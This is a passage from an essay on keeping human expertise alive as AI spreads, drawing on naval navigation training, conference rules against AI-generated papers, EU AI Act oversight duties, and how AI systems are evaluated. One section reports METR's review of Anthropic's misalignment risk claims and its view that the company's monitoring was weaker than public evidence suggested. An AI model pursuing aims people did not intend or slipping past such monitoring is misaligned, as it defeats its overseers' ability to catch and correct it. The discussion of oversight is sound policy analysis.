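The Navy soon partly reversed course. Ocean Navigator reports that it restored the training in 2011 for the officers who navigate its surface warships, and suggests that it did so out of worry about breakdowns and cyberattacks. Michigan Public (2016) mentions a Navy ship that had run aground in the previous decade partly because of trouble with its electronic navigation. The academy resumed teaching the subject to future officers in 2015. Arneson notes that electrical faults and worn equipment could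 also cause the loss of the satellite signal, and that an attack was not the most likely cause.

The academy revived celestial navigation by adding three hours, with homework and tests, to an existing navigation course, which took few resources but taught little skill. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* points out that three hours would not make students proficient with a sextant, and one of the academy's teachers described the new lessons as baby steps. Nearly 600 students a year also encountered the subject on summer training voyages, and the academy's ocean racing team switched off satellite navigation once it was 50 miles from shore. The racers probably learned the most, because they had to rely on their answers. The Navy's announcement gives no figures on the most important measure, whether graduates could fix a ship's position.

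The Navy did show that an institution can quickly restart teaching a skill if another institution has kept it. TheBlaze's *There Was a Stir When the Naval Academy Stopped Teaching This* (2015) reports that the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation and shared part of its curriculum with the Navy. Celestial navigation also suits revival because textbooks set out the full method and the stars move predictably, whereas nobody could have restored weapons designers' judgement from a textbook in a summer.

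Written rules also helped. The Navy put the subject in its manual of what every officer must know, so that a future head of training could not quietly drop it to make room for something newer. That permanence would be a disadvantage for a skill that becomes outdated.

### Mathematicians and computer scientists in 2026

Universities and conferences face a different difficulty, because AI can now produce the work they used as evidence of expertise. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

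The statement defends the reason for having mathematicians, but it contains no enforceable rule and may not persuade an engineer who needs only a correct formula.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further. Its committee believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, with the authors' names on them, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the rules are meant to keep each paper tied to a person who understands it.

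A recorded explanation is easier to fake than a conversation, since an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand little of the work. Naming authors on submissions makes them accountable, but may also favour those whom reviewers already admire. Submissions also rose despite the rules. The public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, though there might have been more without the limits.

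Fortnow's November 2026 blog post *How Will We Judge?* discusses a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider no more than three works that a candidate had produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understood them. This would remove the reward for producing many papers with AI, and live questions are harder to prepare for than a video. The proposal would also take more of the committee's time and could penalise people whose strength is connecting many small results. Candidates who started before July 2026 could still show their full earlier record, an option that later candidates would not have.

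All these measures test whether people can explain a result, but checking one requires a somewhat different skill. A student who learns to explain finished proofs may never get the first-hand experience that let Rajagopal judge the AI's proof, so examiners would also need to set unfamiliar problems and watch how candidates approach them.

### Who evaluates AI systems

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as some that sort job applications, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of the duties on these organisations were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

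The duty gives an overseer a claim on the employer's time and money. But the Act does not require overseers to practice for a set number of hours or pass a test, as aviation rules require of pilots. A firm could satisfy the wording with a short course and still have nobody who would catch a serious error. Regulators could require yearly tests in which overseers have to find planted errors.

Evaluating the most advanced models also takes access that outsiders seldom have. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (their tendency to pursue aims that people did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report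 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers needed the unpublished examples and enough experience of such systems to see what the examples implied. They also had to be free to publish an unwelcome judgement. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish one, even if the company applies no pressure.

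Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the law should place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and require risk assessments and outside testing. Evaluators would stay up to date by seeing new systems before release, but they could also adopt the laboratory's assumptions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

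Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would be long enough for experienced evaluators to run tests, but far too short to train new ones. The evaluators would have to be employed and already doing this kind of work before the wait began.

Governments find it hard to recruit such people even in an older field. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a later review, found about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractors, or roughly one for every thirty. The agency competes for skilled staff with other agencies and private firms. It has offered incentive payments but has not regularly measured whether they work. Public AI institutes recruit from the same market as the companies they test, which can offer shares as well as salaries. An institute that did not record who left, and after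 how long, could spend heavily on recruitment without noticing that it was losing its experienced staff.

Reviewers at the nuclear laboratories spend the rest of the year doing the same work as the people they review, an advantage that AI evaluators mostly lack. An AI institute could come closer to this by giving its staff enough computing power to train and study their own models, though it would be paying for research that a company might do faster.

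### Keeping knowledge current

Practice without AI preserves a skill and shows who still has it, but by itself it adds nothing new. If a surgeon's unaided method is out of date, more practice will only entrench it, so somebody has to compare unaided results with the best available and drop exercises that no longer serve a purpose. Programming needs much more of this review than celestial navigation, which needs little.

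Rotation between evaluation and practical work brings in new knowledge if people move often enough. If half of what an evaluator knows about current AI systems goes out of date each year, an average of 72 per cent of that knowledge would still hold over a one-year posting away from practical work, compared with 34 per cent over a four-year posting. But an evaluator who leaves after a year may only just have learned how to evaluate, and staff who expect to return to a company may evaluate it leniently. An institute might therefore keep a permanent core of people who know how to test and question, and rotate those who supply knowledge of the latest systems.

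Someone must keep paying people to learn things AI already supplies, and paid training posts are one way to do this. They produce successors, as the three-year course at Los Alamos does, but whether those successors are up to date depends on who teaches them and what they work on. A trainee who only maintains old warheads learns maintenance skills, while one who works on the W93 has to solve new problems, supervised by people who remember the old problems.

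Teachers who have recently done the work are the most direct source of current knowledge. In *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) explain that this matters in university teaching because an AI tool may be obsolete within a semester. New kinds of calculator reached classrooms about ten years apart, which gave teachers time to adapt. They recommend building courses around ways of teaching instead of particular tools, and treating students as partners because many already use AI. Their evidence comes from a series of workshops in one physics department, so it illustrates the approach without testing it.

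Recent practitioners may know a lot about this year's models but little about how earlier ones failed. In Deffner and McElreath's simulations, it was better to learn from younger teachers when the world changed often and from older ones when skills were hard to copy. Evaluating AI involves both frequent change and hard-to-copy skills. An institute could have a recent model developer and a veteran investigator examine the same system separately, then each explain to the trainees what the other had missed.
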